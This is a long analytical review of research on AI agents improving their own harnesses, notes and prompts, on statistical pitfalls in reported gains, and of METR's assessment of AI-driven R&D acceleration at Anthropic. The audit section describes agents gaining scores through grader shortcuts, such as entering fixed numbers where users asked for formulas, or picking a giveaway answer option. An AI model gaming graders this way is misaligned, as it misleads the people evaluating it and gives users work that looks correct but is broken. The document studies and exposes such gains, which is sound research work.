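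Results varied widely around the average. Held-out scores rose in 15 lines and fell in 12. Many of the small changes are probably noise, since ten tests of one unchanged harness had a standard deviation of 4.0 points. If that harness is typical, the difference between two single tests would have a standard deviation of about 5.6 points from chance alone. But repeated tests confirmed a gain of about 31 points in one line and a loss of about 17 in another.

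Some models may also have accepted lower scores to save money, because they were instructed both to score high and to use model calls economically. The cost per game fell in 18 lines, and in nine of those the held-out score fell too. In one line with GPT-5.6 Sol, the cost per game fell from $31 to $7 and the score from 44 to 22. The experiment therefore doesn't fully distinguish a failure to improve from a poor trade between score and cost.

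### Deciding whether to keep a revision

The models were allowed to leave a harness unchanged, but every one of the 54 revisions changed at least 84 lines of code, with a median of 449. Lehmann and Vahdati therefore tried a simple rule afterwards, keeping whichever of the three versions scored best on the development games.

The rule chose the original harness in nine lines, the first revision in six and the second in 12. It raised the average held-out gain from 2.80 to 4.53 points, with an interval of 0.81 to 8.68, and five lines got worse instead of 12. The selected versions cost $9.15 per game to run, compared with $7.57 for the final revisions.

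The rule picked a version without using the held-out games, so this gain doesn't come from reporting the best of three test scores. But the researchers thought of the rule after seeing the held-out results, and other rules might have looked worse. A new experiment would have to choose the rule in advance. Even so, the result suggests that models can produce useful revisions before they can judge which ones to keep.

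### Positive transfer with stricter rules

A group led by researchers at Google Cloud built a system around that decision. In *RRSI* (short for "regularized recursive self-improvement"), Xia, Han and colleagues (2026) let Claude Opus 4.8 revise a harness over 20 to 40 rounds, with rules meant to prevent overfitting. In machine learning, regularization means setting limits that stop a system from fitting its practice data too closely.

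- **A limit on edits.** Early candidates may combine several changes, but later ones may contain only a few. This makes it easier to tell which change helped.
- **A record of past attempts.** The model sees which ideas failed before. If progress stalls, it must spend some of its edits on parts of the harness it hasn't changed yet.
- **A check for special cases.** Another copy of the model reads each change before testing and rejects any that contains answers, task names or other details specific to the practice tasks.
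- **An allowance for noise.** The researchers first test the unchanged harness several times to see how much its score varies. A candidate's score may not fall below the best score so far by more than that amount.
- **A price for extra computation.** A candidate that uses more tokens must improve the score enough to justify them.
- **Removal of dead weight.** The system marks parts that haven't recently produced a gain as targets for deletion.

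Let ΔS be the gain in score and ΔC the proportional increase in token use. A candidate whose gain exceeds the noise must satisfy

ΔC ≤ β₀ + β₁ΔS

where β₀ is the increase allowed for a negligible gain and β₁ sets how much more each additional point can buy.

The researchers ran the search in three fields and tested each final harness, unchanged, on other tasks.

| Practice tasks | Gain in practice | Held-out tasks | Gain on held-out tasks |
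|---|---|---|---|
| Terminal-Bench 2.1 (typed commands) | 6.0 | SWE-bench Verified (software repairs) | 1.8 |
| Harvey LAB (legal work) | 1.1 | Other Harvey LAB tasks | 2.3 |
| | | JobBench (workplace tasks) | 4.7 |
| | | GDPval (workplace tasks) | 3.5 |
| | | APEX-Agents (workplace tasks) | 3.7 |
| EngDesign (engineering) | 4.9 | Frontier-Eng (engineering) | 4.3 |

All six held-out scores rose. AI judges grade the legal tasks and some of the workplace tasks, so a harness might score higher there by learning a writing style that those judges rate highly. But the gain was just as large on the engineering work, where simulations and other fixed tests do the grading.

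These results are fairly good evidence that the three final harnesses are better than the originals. They are weaker evidence that the method would succeed again, because four of the six tests used the same harness, and the published comparisons include only one final harness per method, without error bars. Lehmann and Vahdati's 27 lines show how much results can vary between attempts.

The new harnesses also use more computation. On the legal tasks, the final version used 2.42 million tokens per attempt, 55% more than the original, so the comparison doesn't meet the condition of equal budgets.

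The model that proposes changes and the rules for accepting them stay fixed, so the system doesn't revise its own method of improvement, despite its name. The experiment therefore tests whether the system retains its gains, not whether it gets better at improving itself.

### What could explain the difference

Xia and colleagues compared RRSI with four earlier methods, using the same starting harness, model, practice tasks and number of candidates for each. All four earlier methods improved more than RRSI on the legal practice tasks. On new legal tasks, they gained between 1.6 and 2.3 points, about as much as RRSI's 2.3. RRSI did clearly better only on the three workplace benchmarks, where it gained 3.9 points on average and the others ranged from a gain of about 1 point to a loss of 1.7.

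RRSI's advantage therefore seems to lie in transfer to a different kind of work. The older methods did just as well in this experiment on new tasks of the same kind, which most of the other re-tests examined. Something all five methods shared must explain why their gains carried over to those tasks.

| Study | What changes | Practice | Condition for keeping a change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ye and colleagues | Notes | One pass through 267 to 910 tasks | None based on results |
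| Piao and colleagues | One skill | Up to 20 rounds | Varies by method |
| Lehmann and Vahdati | Whole harness | Five games, two revisions | The program must run |
| Xia and colleagues | Whole harness | 61 to 120 tasks, 20 to 40 rounds | Score, cost and content |

More practice tasks are one likely reason. A trick that suits only one task can noticeably raise the average across five games but barely affects the average across 120 legal tasks. The starting point may matter too. Xia and colleagues began with working harnesses designed by people and used a strong model throughout, while Lehmann and Vahdati's models started from almost nothing, and some were too weak to play the games well with any harness.

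Testing each change before keeping it probably also helps. ReasoningBank keeps its notes without testing them, and Lehmann and Vahdati's models kept every revision. But testing on the practice tasks isn't enough for wider transfer, because some of Piao and colleagues' methods did that too, as did the four rivals that gained little or nothing on the workplace benchmarks.

The best evidence about RRSI's additional rules comes from switching them off. The workplace column is the average over the three workplace benchmarks.

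| Version | Legal practice tasks | New legal tasks | Workplace tasks | Million tokens per attempt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original harness | 89.4 | 86.9 | 39.7 | 1.56 |
| No additional rules | 92.8 | 88.9 | 40.3 | 3.80 |
| Without rules on proposing changes | 90.7 | 88.8 | 41.9 | 2.69 |
| Without rules on accepting changes | 91.5 | 88.7 | 41.0 | 3.59 |
| All rules | 90.5 | 89.2 | 43.6 | 2.42 |

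Without the rules, the practice score was the highest of all, but the gain on workplace tasks shrank from 3.9 points to 0.6. The version without rules also used the most tokens, so RRSI can't owe its lead over that version to using more tokens. Both groups of rules seem to contribute. The experiment doesn't test each rule separately, so it can't show whether the check for special cases, the allowance for noise or the limit on cost matters most. Differences of one or two points between single harnesses could also be luck.

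The rules did not eliminate overfitting in programming. RRSI gained 6.0 points on its practice benchmark and 1.8 on software repairs, a difference of 4.2 points. With Gemini 3.5 Flash in place of Claude Opus 4.8, the gains were 14.1 and 2.2, a difference of 11.9. Part of the difference may arise because both models already scored above 75% on software repairs, which left less room for improvement. Still, both differences are closer to Lehmann and Vahdati's adaptation gap of 5.62 than to full transfer.

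A direct test would apply RRSI's rules to Lehmann and Vahdati's games, with several independent lines for each model and a matching set of lines without the rules. If the rules are responsible, the lines with them should gain more on the held-out games at the same cost. If neither set improves, the larger supply of practice tasks or the better starting harness would be the more likely explanation.

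## Statistical audits of reported gains

Suppose an agent writes five versions of its notes that are all equally good, and tests each version once. If evaluation noise has a standard deviation of 4.5 points, the highest-scoring version will, on average, score about 5.2 points above the mean of the five. In a second test, its expected lead would be zero.

The apparent lead of 5.2 points is the standard deviation, 4.5 points, multiplied by 1.16. The highest of five random draws from a bell curve is, on average, 1.16 standard deviations above the mean. With 16 versions, the multiplier rises to 1.77 and the apparent lead to 8 points. Statisticians call this the winner's curse, and it affects any system that proposes changes and keeps the one with the best score.

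In practice some versions really are better than others, so part of the winner's lead is real. Hu and Tang (2026), in *The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops*, adapt a standard formula for the rest. In its simplest form, it is

overstatement = κ × e² / √(s² + e²)

where e is the standard deviation of the noise, s is the standard deviation of the versions' true quality, and κ is the multiplier. If s is zero, the whole 5.2-point lead is luck. If s is also 4.5, the winner looks 7.4 points better than average and really is 3.7 points better. Choosing the top scorer then makes sense, but the developer should test it again before reporting a gain.

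The problem grows when a system uses the same few test items in every round to choose changes. Hu and Tang had small Qwen models rewrite their own instructions for tasks such as classifying questions and solving school maths problems. A model kept any rewrite that scored higher than the current instruction. When the models used 16 items to choose rewrites, the final instruction scored 13 to 20 points higher on those items than on held-out items. With 256 items, the difference was 1 to 5 points.

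In *PACE*, Shawn (2026) compares using the keep-if-higher rule to testing many hypotheses on one dataset and believing whichever ones succeed. In runs where no large improvement was available, small models following this rule adopted 13 to 21 changes each, and 72% to 100% of those changes brought no improvement on a separate set of problems.

Shawn's alternative works like a series of bets. The system starts with a stake of 1 and ignores problems that the old and new versions both solve or both fail. Each problem that only the new version solves multiplies the stake by 1.5, and each that only the old version solves halves it. The system adopts the change if the stake reaches 20, which takes at least eight wins. If the new version is no better, the chance of reaching 20 is at most 5%, however long the test continues.

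When Shawn hid one large improvement among useless edits, this rule adopted only the improvement. With a smaller improvement, however, the agent gained 14 points under the strict rule and 18 under the ordinary one. Hu and Tang also found that none of the stricter rules they tried beat the ordinary rule over complete runs. One possible reason is that when a version is adopted through a lucky score, later versions have to beat that score, so the ordinary rule becomes stricter by itself.

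### Noise in the test and differences between runs

In November 2026, Zeng, Lan and colleagues published a much larger audit, *The Resolution Hypothesis*. They tested seven improvement methods with six models, including GPT-5.6 Terra and Kimi K3, in 1,030 independent runs. GEPA rewrites an agent's prompt, SkillOpt-Lite and Trace2Skill write skills, and ReasoningBank keeps notes. HarnessLens, Meta-Harness and AHE edit the harness.

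The main experiments used four benchmarks: household chores in a text simulation (ALFWorld), spreadsheet editing (SpreadsheetBench), questions about US Treasury documents (OfficeQA) and tasks done with typed commands (Terminal-Bench). None involves operating a screen with a mouse. The researchers couldn't afford every combination, so they ran only the four text-based methods with all six models and used only three models on Terminal-Bench.

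They ran each method at least eight times from scratch on each combination of model and benchmark that they tested, then evaluated each resulting agent 8 or 16 times. This let them split the variance of a reported score into two parts:

variance of one score = σ² + τ²

Here σ is the standard deviation of the evaluation noise, and τ is the standard deviation of true quality among agents from separate runs of the same method.

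Either part can be the larger one. With DeepSeek V4 Flash on Terminal-Bench, ReasoningBank had a σ of 4.5 points and a τ of zero, so its runs produced equally good notes and their scores differed only because of noise. With GPT-5.4 nano on OfficeQA, Meta-Harness had a σ of 2.2 points and a τ of 12.3. Some of its runs produced a much better harness than others, and repeated tests of a single harness could not have shown that difference.

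To show that one particular changed agent beats the original, a researcher needs to test both agents repeatedly, but nothing more, because only σ matters. To show that one method beats another, the researcher also has to run each method repeatedly, because every run produces a different agent.

### How many runs a comparison needs

For a comparison of two methods, the number of runs of each is

N = 2 × ((1.96 + 0.84) / Δ)² × (τ² + σ²)

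where Δ is the true difference between the methods. The constants 1.96 and 0.84 correspond to a 5% chance of a false alarm when the methods are equal and an 80% chance of detecting the difference when it exists.

The researchers set Δ to 3.4 points, the median lead of a new method over its strongest rival in 171 results from nine papers. On Terminal-Bench, a single run evaluated once has a typical combined standard deviation of 4.1 points. The formula then gives 2 × (2.80 / 3.4)² × 4.1², or about 23 runs per method.

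| Benchmark | Runs to detect 1.2 points | 3.4 points | 6.6 points | 3.4 points, with many tests of each agent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SpreadsheetBench | 33 | 5 | 2 | 1 |
| OfficeQA | 75 | 10 | 3 | 5 |
| ALFWorld | 152 | 19 | 6 | 9 |
| Terminal-Bench | 181 | 23 | 6 | 3 |

The last column shows how much repeated testing reduces the number of runs when most of the variation is evaluation noise. On Terminal-Bench, the number falls from 23 to 3, although each of the three agents must then be tested many times.

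Published comparisons rarely come close to these numbers. None of the 171 results included an error bar, and only six averaged over more than one run. Zeng and colleagues simulated a results table with one run per method and checked how often the truly best of the four text-based methods got the top score. It did so 33% of the time on Terminal-Bench and 51% to 73% of the time on the other benchmarks, compared with 25% for a random guess.

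The published leads may still be real. If a method came out 3 points ahead in most of 50 separate comparisons, that would be good evidence that it is better, even though no single comparison could establish the lead. But a developer choosing a method for one kind of task usually has only one or two relevant results.

### Whether better versions exist among the candidates

The researchers' main hypothesis is that these systems can produce good changes but often stall because they can't recognise them. To test whether the systems can produce good changes, the researchers had a model write 100 skills based on ten Terminal-Bench tasks, then tried each skill 16 times on ten other tasks.

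A skill chosen at random from the 100 gave a success rate of 49.2%. Choosing the best skill for each task gave an estimated 61.8%, but most of that increase is the winner's curse. In simulations where all 100 skills were equally good, the same procedure gave about 58.4%. The remaining 3.4 points are moderate evidence that some skills really are better, because the excess ranged from 2.2 to 6.4 points under other statistical assumptions, and the smallest value was within the range of chance.

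Zeng and colleagues also point to a single skill that scored 57.5% across all ten tasks, 8.3 points above the average, but luck could account for much of that lead. Each skill had 160 attempts, and if every attempt were a coin flip, the top scorer among 100 identical skills would typically beat the average by nearly 10 points. The lead expected from luck would be smaller on tasks that are mostly easy or mostly hard.

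### Whether selection finds them

To test the other part of the hypothesis, the researchers applied selection rules to a second set of 100 skills. The rules used the results of one or two attempts with each skill, and the researchers used the remaining attempts to determine which skills were better. Given two skills, the ordinary rule of preferring the higher score picked the better one 49.7% of the time, about the same as chance. The rules built into SkillOpt-Lite and GEPA were right 48.6% of the time, and AI judges that read the full record of an attempt were right 45% to 49% of the time.

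This test gives the rules very little information, since one attempt at one task yields only a pass or a fail. An actual run on Terminal-Bench scores each candidate on 18 tasks, so the researchers also re-tested every version that SkillOpt-Lite and GEPA had adopted in eight runs each with two models. The systems' own scores had shown gains of 6.9 to 9.0 points. When the researchers gave each version eight new attempts at the same 18 tasks, the results ranged from a gain of 0.4 points to a loss of 3.2.

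All eight runs of a method began with the same agent, but the mistakes also made their results diverge. By the last round, the true quality of their agents had a standard deviation of roughly 2 to 5 points, which is about as large as the leads that papers report for one method over another.

### Large gains and faulty graders

Some published gains are far too large to be noise. For example, SkillOpt-Lite reported improvements of 36 to 45 points on SpreadsheetBench. Zeng and colleagues examined the largest gains on twelve benchmarks, using GPT-5.4 nano, DeepSeek V4 Flash and GPT-5.6 Luna. The twelve include three of the four main benchmarks (all but Terminal-Bench) and nine others on mathematics, document questions, web search and similar tasks.

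They read the improved prompts and skills line by line to find the one instruction most likely to explain each gain, then added only that instruction to the original agent. Across 27 combinations of model and benchmark, the single instruction added in each case reproduced a median of 90% of the gain.

The instruction usually exploited a grader shortcut. On SpreadsheetBench, the grader didn't calculate formulas and treated every formula cell as empty, so the instruction was to write finished numbers and never formulas. On LiveMathematicianBench, a multiple-choice test, some questions included an option saying that another answer is correct but a stronger result can be proved. That option was the right answer in all 85 questions where it appeared, so an agent could pick it without doing any mathematics.

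The researchers then repaired the graders of eight benchmarks. They restored official procedures or accepted correct answers in other wordings, and on LiveMathematicianBench they scored only the questions without the giveaway option. The median gain fell from 17.6 points to 0.8. These are five of the results, with all scores in per cent:

| Benchmark and model | Original agent | Improved agent | Original plus one instruction | Original, repaired grader | Improved, repaired grader |
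|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SpreadsheetBench, GPT-5.6 Luna | 35.3 | 73.7 | 75.2 | 69.4 | 75.3 |
| AIME 2025, GPT-5.4 nano | 32.0 | 87.3 | 86.7 | 85.8 | 87.7 |
| DocVQA, GPT-5.4 nano | 61.0 | 82.0 | 79.9 | 88.3 | 88.1 |
| LiveMathematicianBench, GPT-5.6 Luna | 37.0 | 73.8 | 46.7 | 60.8 | 59.6 |
| HotpotQA, DeepSeek V4 Flash | 57.4 | 71.0 | 67.1 | 78.3 | 85.9 |

In the AIME row, the original agent could already solve most of these competition problems, but the grader accepted only a bare whole number. Through the improvement method, the agent learned to give its answers in that format. This is useful to someone whose software needs exactly that format, but the agent did not get better at mathematics.

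The SpreadsheetBench shortcut could make the work worse. In 151 of the 281 test tasks, the user asks for a formula. Entering a fixed number instead passes the grader, but the number won't update when the user changes the data. Neither held-out tasks nor a frozen control would have revealed this problem, as with the agent that learned which cells its grader checked.

SpreadsheetBench also provides the clearest support for the hypothesis about noise. With the faulty grader, writing numbers instead of formulas raised the score by about 30 points, and SkillOpt-Lite with GPT-5.4 nano discovered this in all eight runs. With the repaired grader, it still added about 6 points because the new software couldn't calculate some formulas, but that is only two or three more passes on the 39 tasks used for selection. Only 2 of the 12 agents that were improved using the repaired grader kept the practice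 of writing numbers.

### Gains that survived the repair

Reproducing a gain with a one-sentence instruction does not prove that the gain came from a shortcut. On HoVer, a fact-checking benchmark, telling the agent in a single instruction to search for articles it hadn't yet found reproduced 91% of DeepSeek's gain, and the researchers found no fault in the grader. GEPA's gain on HotpotQA also held up, at 5.5 to 7.6 points, because the agent had become better at finding relevant articles.

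The largest real gains were on ALFWorld. Meta-Harness and AHE raised the scores of two models by 16 to 32 points, mainly because the original harness kept only the last two steps of the agent's history. One run that changed only how much history was kept gained 29 points. As with the two memory settings on ARC-AGI-3, a single repair to a badly configured harness can raise scores more than many rounds of small changes. The audit therefore shows that most of the large gains on these benchmarks were false, but not that all large gains are.

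### Remedies

The most direct remedy is to test each candidate more times before choosing one. Zeng and colleagues ran SkillOpt-Lite 16 times with an average of 16 validation attempts per candidate instead of one. The mean final test score rose from 61.4% to 64.4%. The best agent's score rose from 64.8% to 72.7%, but the mean is a better guide to what a developer can expect from one run. This approach also requires 16 times as much validation.

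Adding test items helped less consistently in Hu and Tang's experiments, where larger selection sets improved held-out results on question classification but not on maths problems. If a model proposes few real improvements, better measurement makes the reported gain more accurate but does little to improve the agent.

Auditors can measure how an agent works as well as whether it succeeds. Zeng and colleagues counted how often an agent checked its work in a way that would let it see an error message. The variance of this measure was 13 to 57 times smaller than that of the pass-or-fail result, so auditors can use it to detect changes in behaviour after far fewer attempts. But nobody has shown that agents with more such checks solve more tasks, and the researchers recommend the measure only for diagnosis.

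They also suggest testing the two halves of a system separately, by measuring how good its best proposals are and how much of that quality its selection rule recovers. A developer would then know which half to work on.

### Lessons written from bad luck

ReasoningBank normally keeps every note, so it has no selection step for luck to distort, but luck can still affect what the notes recommend. *Lessons from Luck* (Nakayashiki, 2026) tested this with 256 invented office and computing jobs, each with two tools. In a log of hundreds of runs, one tool succeeded 80% to 93% of the time and the other 50% to 70%.

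In the main test, an agent had sensibly used the better tool, which happened to fail. A model wrote a lesson from that run using ReasoningBank's instructions. A new session of the same model then received the lesson and the full log, was told that the run had failed, and chose a tool for the next run. Across 11 models, the new sessions chose the worse tool an average of 11.6% of the time, compared with 0.4% when an irrelevant note replaced the lesson.

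Models varied widely around this average. Qwen 3.8 Max chose the worse tool 39% of the time, while Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol never did. Some of these choices were defensible, since a recent failure can be a sign that a tool has broken. The effect fell from 18 points to about 4 when the log included a statement that failures were independent accidents.

Changing the instructions for writing lessons helped. Asking the model to judge the decision by what the agent knew at the time lowered the rate to 7.5%. Using the same instruction after successes and failures, with permission to say that nothing needed to change, lowered it to 3.1%. The experiment covers one lesson read once, so it doesn't show whether such errors accumulate or fade in a memory with hundreds of notes.

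### An untrained model that seemed to improve

Similar errors affect claims about changes to a model's weights. *Phantom Gains* (Xu, Yan and colleagues, August 2026) studied models trained on their own answers. Such training can make a model more reliable on problems it already solves occasionally, or enable it to solve new ones. To tell these effects apart, researchers often count the problems that a model never solved before training but solved at least once afterwards.

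Xu and colleagues applied this count to a model that had received no training. Qwen3-8B, an open model with 8 billion parameters, made 128 attempts at each of 60 problems from the 2025 and 2026 AIME mathematics competitions. It failed every attempt on 25 of them. In a second round of 128 attempts, the same model solved 7 of those 25.

Each of the seven was a single success in 128 attempts. If a model has a 1% chance of solving a problem on each attempt, it will fail all 128 attempts 28% of the time. It then has a 72% chance of solving the problem at least once in the next 128, which would count as a new ability.

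Requiring two successes removes all seven cases, but it doesn't rule out apparent gains without training. The researchers compared 11 separate evaluations of the untrained model in 110 ordered pairs, and an average of 5.8% of the previously unsolved problems still met the stricter requirement. One form of self-training had produced a rate of 4.8%, so the stricter count couldn't distinguish it from no training.

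### The pooled baseline and the exact test

The researchers' solution begins by combining all 11 evaluations of the untrained model into one baseline. This required no new experiments, because every training experiment had started with a fresh evaluation of that model. The combined baseline contains 1,408 attempts at each of the 60 problems, and only 10 problems were never solved.

They then apply Fisher's exact test to each problem. The test calculates how likely it is that so many of the successes would fall among the 128 attempts after training if training had made no difference. Suppose a problem has no successes in the 1,408 earlier attempts and two in the 128 later ones. The chance that both would fall in the later group is 128/1,536 × 127/1,535, or 0.7%. With only one success, it is 8.3%, which is too high to count as evidence.

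Testing 60 problems at a 5% threshold could produce up to three false alarms on average. The researchers therefore used a correction that limits the expected share of false alarms among the detected improvements to 5%. As a check, they treated each of the 11 evaluations of the untrained agent as if it came after training, and the test detected no improvements.

### Learning from its own answers and from a stronger model

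Xu and colleagues compared four kinds of training on the same stream of other mathematics problems. In the first, the model answered each problem eight times and trained on the solutions that agreed with the most common answer. In the second, known as STaR, it trained on its own solutions that matched the answer key. In the third, it was rewarded for agreeing with the most common answer, which made solutions with that answer more likely and others less likely. For comparison with these self-improvement methods, the fourth trained the model on correct solutions written by gpt-oss-120b, a much larger model.

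The table divides the 60 competition problems into 22 that the untrained model solved at most 5 times in 1,408 attempts and 38 that it solved more often.

| Training | Runs counted | Change in accuracy, points | Improved among the 22 rarely solved | Improved among the other 38 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Own answers, majority vote | 3 | −1.5 to +3.3 | 0 to 2 | 3 to 17 |
| Own answers, answer key | 1 | +1.8 | 2 | 9 |
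| Own answers, majority vote as reward | 1 | +1.6 | 1 | 11 |
| Stronger model's answers | 3 | +13.0 to +15.8 | 8 to 11 | 25 or 26 |
| None | 11 | – | 0 | 0 |

The difference probably comes from the source of the solutions. Self-training can only reinforce solutions the model already produces, so it mostly makes existing abilities more reliable. A stronger model can supply methods the student rarely uses. STaR and training on the stronger model's answers are fairly comparable, since both kept only solutions with the correct final answer and used a similar number of examples.

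The stronger model's answers also raised overall accuracy much more, which alone could have produced more detections everywhere. The researchers checked this with a statistical model and found that the extra improvement on rarely solved problems was larger than the overall gain would explain.

The result doesn't establish that the student learned to solve problems it previously couldn't solve. On the ten problems with no successes in 1,408 attempts, training on the stronger model's answers improved five in at least one run, while the self-training methods together improved two. Chance could easily produce that difference. The evidence against reward training is also weak. All three reward-training runs broke down into endless repetition, and in the one included in the table, 76% of the final answers ran out of space before finishing.

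### Losses behind an average gain

Xu and colleagues also looked for problems the models had become worse at. They used 1,163 school competition problems of medium difficulty, chosen because small changes in ability would show up clearly. STaR raised average accuracy by 5.6 points, but 106 problems went from usually solved to usually failed. Retesting the untrained model typically produced about 8 such losses.

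In one case, the untrained model converted 199 to binary, counted the ones and zeros, and got the right answer in 104 of 128 attempts. After majority-vote training, it succeeded in only 8. In the published example, it still converted the number correctly but counted six ones instead of five.

Some apparent losses were artefacts of the test. The model that learned from gpt-oss-120b picked up its long-winded style. After the first round, 65% of its answers on these problems hit the length limit, up from 17%. The grader counted those as failures, which made this training look the most harmful. Among finished answers, accuracy rose from 66% to 85%.

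Testing each problem only once would also have misled the researchers. They set the untrained model to always choose the most probable next piece of text, which should produce the same answer each time. But the verdicts on 15 of 200 problems changed between two tests. Much of this variation came from the server processing many requests together, which slightly alters the arithmetic. In a separate comparison, sending requests one at a time reduced the changes from 16 to 4.

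All of these results concern one 8-billion-parameter model, three rounds of training and mathematics problems, and none involve computer use. They don't show that longer training, a larger model or self-generated practice problems would fail in the same way. Applying the method to computer-using agents would also be expensive. Making 128 attempts at each of the 108 tasks in OSWorld 2.0 would cost about $1 million for a single version of an agent, based on the $72 per task that Claude Opus 4.8 cost.

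### Checks for a new claim

Anyone who reports that an agent has improved itself can apply most of these lessons on a smaller budget. The lessons add detail to the basic requirements of held-out tasks, repeated runs and a frozen control.

1. Calculate every reported statistic for the frozen control too, including counts of newly solved tasks. Xu and colleagues found that four evaluations were too few for such a count. Depending on which four they used, the apparent rate of new abilities in an untrained model ranged from 2% to 10%, and it took nine to get a stable figure.
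2. Report the gain on held-out tasks with its margin of error. Hu and Tang found that 64 held-out items remove the bias on average, but a single estimate is still typically off by about 6 points.
3. Match the number of tests to the size of the gain. With noise of 4.5 points, the sample-size formula gives about 4 tests of each version for a true gain of 10 points and 28 for a gain of 3.4.
4. If the claim is about a method, run the whole improvement process several times from the start and publish both σ and τ.
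5. Compare results task by task, counting losses and unfinished attempts as well as gains.
6. Read what the agent changed. Add the most suspicious instruction to the original agent by itself, and if that reproduces most of the gain, find out whether the instruction improves the work or only suits the grader. For a spreadsheet agent, this can be as simple as opening a finished file, changing an input and seeing whether the total updates.

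## An outside assessment of self-improvement inside an AI company

AI companies make a larger claim than the ones tested so far, which is that agents working alongside their staff speed up the development of the next models. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* says that people at the company supply the goal and Claude can usually find the method. Claude matches or outperforms skilled people at carrying out a well-specified experiment, but is much worse at judging which goals to pursue.

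Some people at the company expect that gap to close soon. In *Import AI 455*, Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark (2026) gives a chance of more than 60% that by the end of 2028 an AI system could build its own successor with no human involvement.

### Evidence that could test the claim

Benchmarks can't settle claims of self-improvement. Chan, Padarath and colleagues (2026) point out in *Measuring AI R&D Automation* that benchmarks mostly test software engineering and leave out other parts of research, such as coming up with ideas and deciding which to try. A high score also doesn't show how much faster a team works once the agent is part of its routine.

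Staff output bears more directly on the question but is hard to interpret. In the second quarter of 2026, the typical Anthropic engineer merged eight times as much code per day as in 2024, a figure that Anthropic says almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity. Thomas Kwa of METR argued in July that, under standard economic assumptions, the increase still implies that individual researchers became more than twice as productive. Kwa also listed ways this estimate could be wrong. AI-written code may be more than twice as long as human code that does the same job. Much of it may be low-stakes code that nobody would have written before, worth 5% to 20% as much as ordinary code. Researchers may also be producing code because they enjoy it, even though it doesn't help their research.

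Even a correct figure for researchers' productivity would not show how fast the whole company is moving, because research also needs computing power. Kwa guesses that researchers would have to become about 3.5 times as productive for research and development as a whole to go twice as fast.

A trial can measure the effect of AI directly by having people do some tasks with it and others without. In METR's *Progress Report June-August 2025* (2025), software developers took 19% longer with AI while believing that it had made them faster. Those tools are long out of date, so the 19% means little for today's agents, but the result is still a good reason to distrust people's impressions of their own speed. Trials also cover only single tasks, so they can't measure AI's effect on a whole company such as Anthropic, which would require a second copy of the company working without AI.

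The remaining option is to measure how fast the models improve, after allowing for the extra hardware. Researchers often do this with "effective compute", which counts a more efficient training method as if it were more hardware. If a company keeps the same chips but needs only a third of the computation to reach the same result, its effective compute has tripled. METR's *Forecasting the Impacts of AI R&D Acceleration* (2025) used growth in effective compute to define a threefold acceleration of progress, though some forecasters in the study seem to have understood the definition differently. A measure like this can show that progress has sped up, but finding the cause takes other evidence.

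### METR's eleven weeks at Anthropic

METR's staff examined Anthropic's research and development from 12 August to 29 October 2026 and published *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* on 5 November. Anthropic's safety policy sets a threshold at which AI speeds up research enough to fit two years of progress into one. Rodriguez writes in *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?* that by the time its models reach that threshold, the company plans to have made them harder to steal and to be monitoring everything that happens in its AI development. Anthropic's own view, set out in a risk report in August, was that its models were still below the threshold.

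METR had already raised doubts about Anthropic's arguments on such points in May, when it reviewed an earlier risk report. It found that the report's staff survey provided little evidence, partly because of the small sample and the way the questions were framed. The report also overlooked the possibility that AI could greatly speed up research well before automating all of it.

This time METR could look at internal records. According to the parts of its report that Zvi Mowshowitz quotes, they included:

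- benchmark scores for unreleased models, with sample tasks and the amounts that agents spent on them
- the history of efficiency gains in pretraining and in reinforcement learning, the later stage that rewards a model for good results
- training compute, broken down by area
- headcount, and which staff were responsible for which advances
- staff surveys, the volume of code, and spending on agents over time
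- internal documents about research that agents had done by themselves
- about 15 interviews with key staff, which excluded particularly sensitive topics.

Anthropic withheld a few items as too sensitive. It also lent METR two of its researchers, who collected data and did some of the analysis, so the assessment was not fully independent of the company. METR doesn't accept payment for its work, but it uses access and model credits from AI companies, as KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says* explains.

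### Where the figure of 1.9 comes from

The main public number comes from Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, a composite of benchmark scores. METR compared how fast the index rose before and after October 2025:

acceleration = (points gained per year since October 2025) / (points gained per year before)

The result was 1.9, with a 95% confidence interval from 1.5 to 2.8. If the index used to rise by 10 points a year, for example, it has since risen by about 19 a year.

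Three unreleased models contribute to that estimate. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* gives their codenames as Model 2, Model 3 and Model 4 and reports that their training ended between July and October. Anthropic had previously published a figure of 1.7, and Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that METR's estimate is higher because it includes the new models. These models are at the far end of the trend line, where a few points can change the slope considerably.

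The choice of October 2025 matters as well. *Over eight months of progress in two*, an earlier analysis of Claude Mythos Preview, shows that Anthropic's index could give an acceleration of 1.86 or 4.28, depending on the date chosen to split the trend. It also notes that the index includes internal benchmarks, which outsiders can't run.

METR's overall judgement allows for more uncertainty than the interval does. Most project staff think that, as of October 2026, Anthropic is probably improving its models about twice as fast as it did between March 2024 and October 2025, though they would not be surprised by 1.3 or 3 times. The judgement covers only well-specified tasks, and METR reports considerable remaining disagreement within the team.

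### Attributing the acceleration to AI

METR's best guess is that about 80% of Anthropic's current acceleration comes from its use of AI. If that share applies to the added speed, and the company now moves at twice its old pace, AI accounts for 0.8 of the extra 1.0, and without it Anthropic would move at 1.2 times its old pace. If the company actually moves at 1.3 times its old pace, AI adds 0.24, and if it moves at 3 times, AI adds 1.6. The estimate of AI's effect therefore varies almost sevenfold even if the 80% is correct.

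The firmest step in the argument concerns compute. Anthropic trains its models with more compute each year, but it did so before October 2025 too, so the old trend already includes that growth. Compute could explain a steeper trend only if its own growth had sped up. METR had Anthropic's figures for training compute and is confident that this was not the cause. That answers one rival explanation of an earlier jump, a single unusually large increase in training compute, which Todd raised in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*

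METR's statement is only about training compute, however. Researchers also need compute for experiments, and Todd estimates that Anthropic's revenue has grown about tenfold a year, which could pay for many more experiments. To attribute the acceleration to AI, one would have to rule out faster growth in experiments as well.

The next step relies much more on judgement. A burst of hiring, a new source of data or a research breakthrough might have started the acceleration, but Rodriguez says that none of these can explain how long it has lasted. METR thinks that causes other than AI probably played a large part in late 2025 and that AI's share has grown since. Ruling out causes in this way works less well if several occurred in succession. A breakthrough in the autumn, new staff in the spring and better data in the summer could together keep progress fast for a year. METR's records of who was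 responsible for which advances may have helped it weigh that possibility, but Anthropic redacted most of the reasoning behind the 80%.

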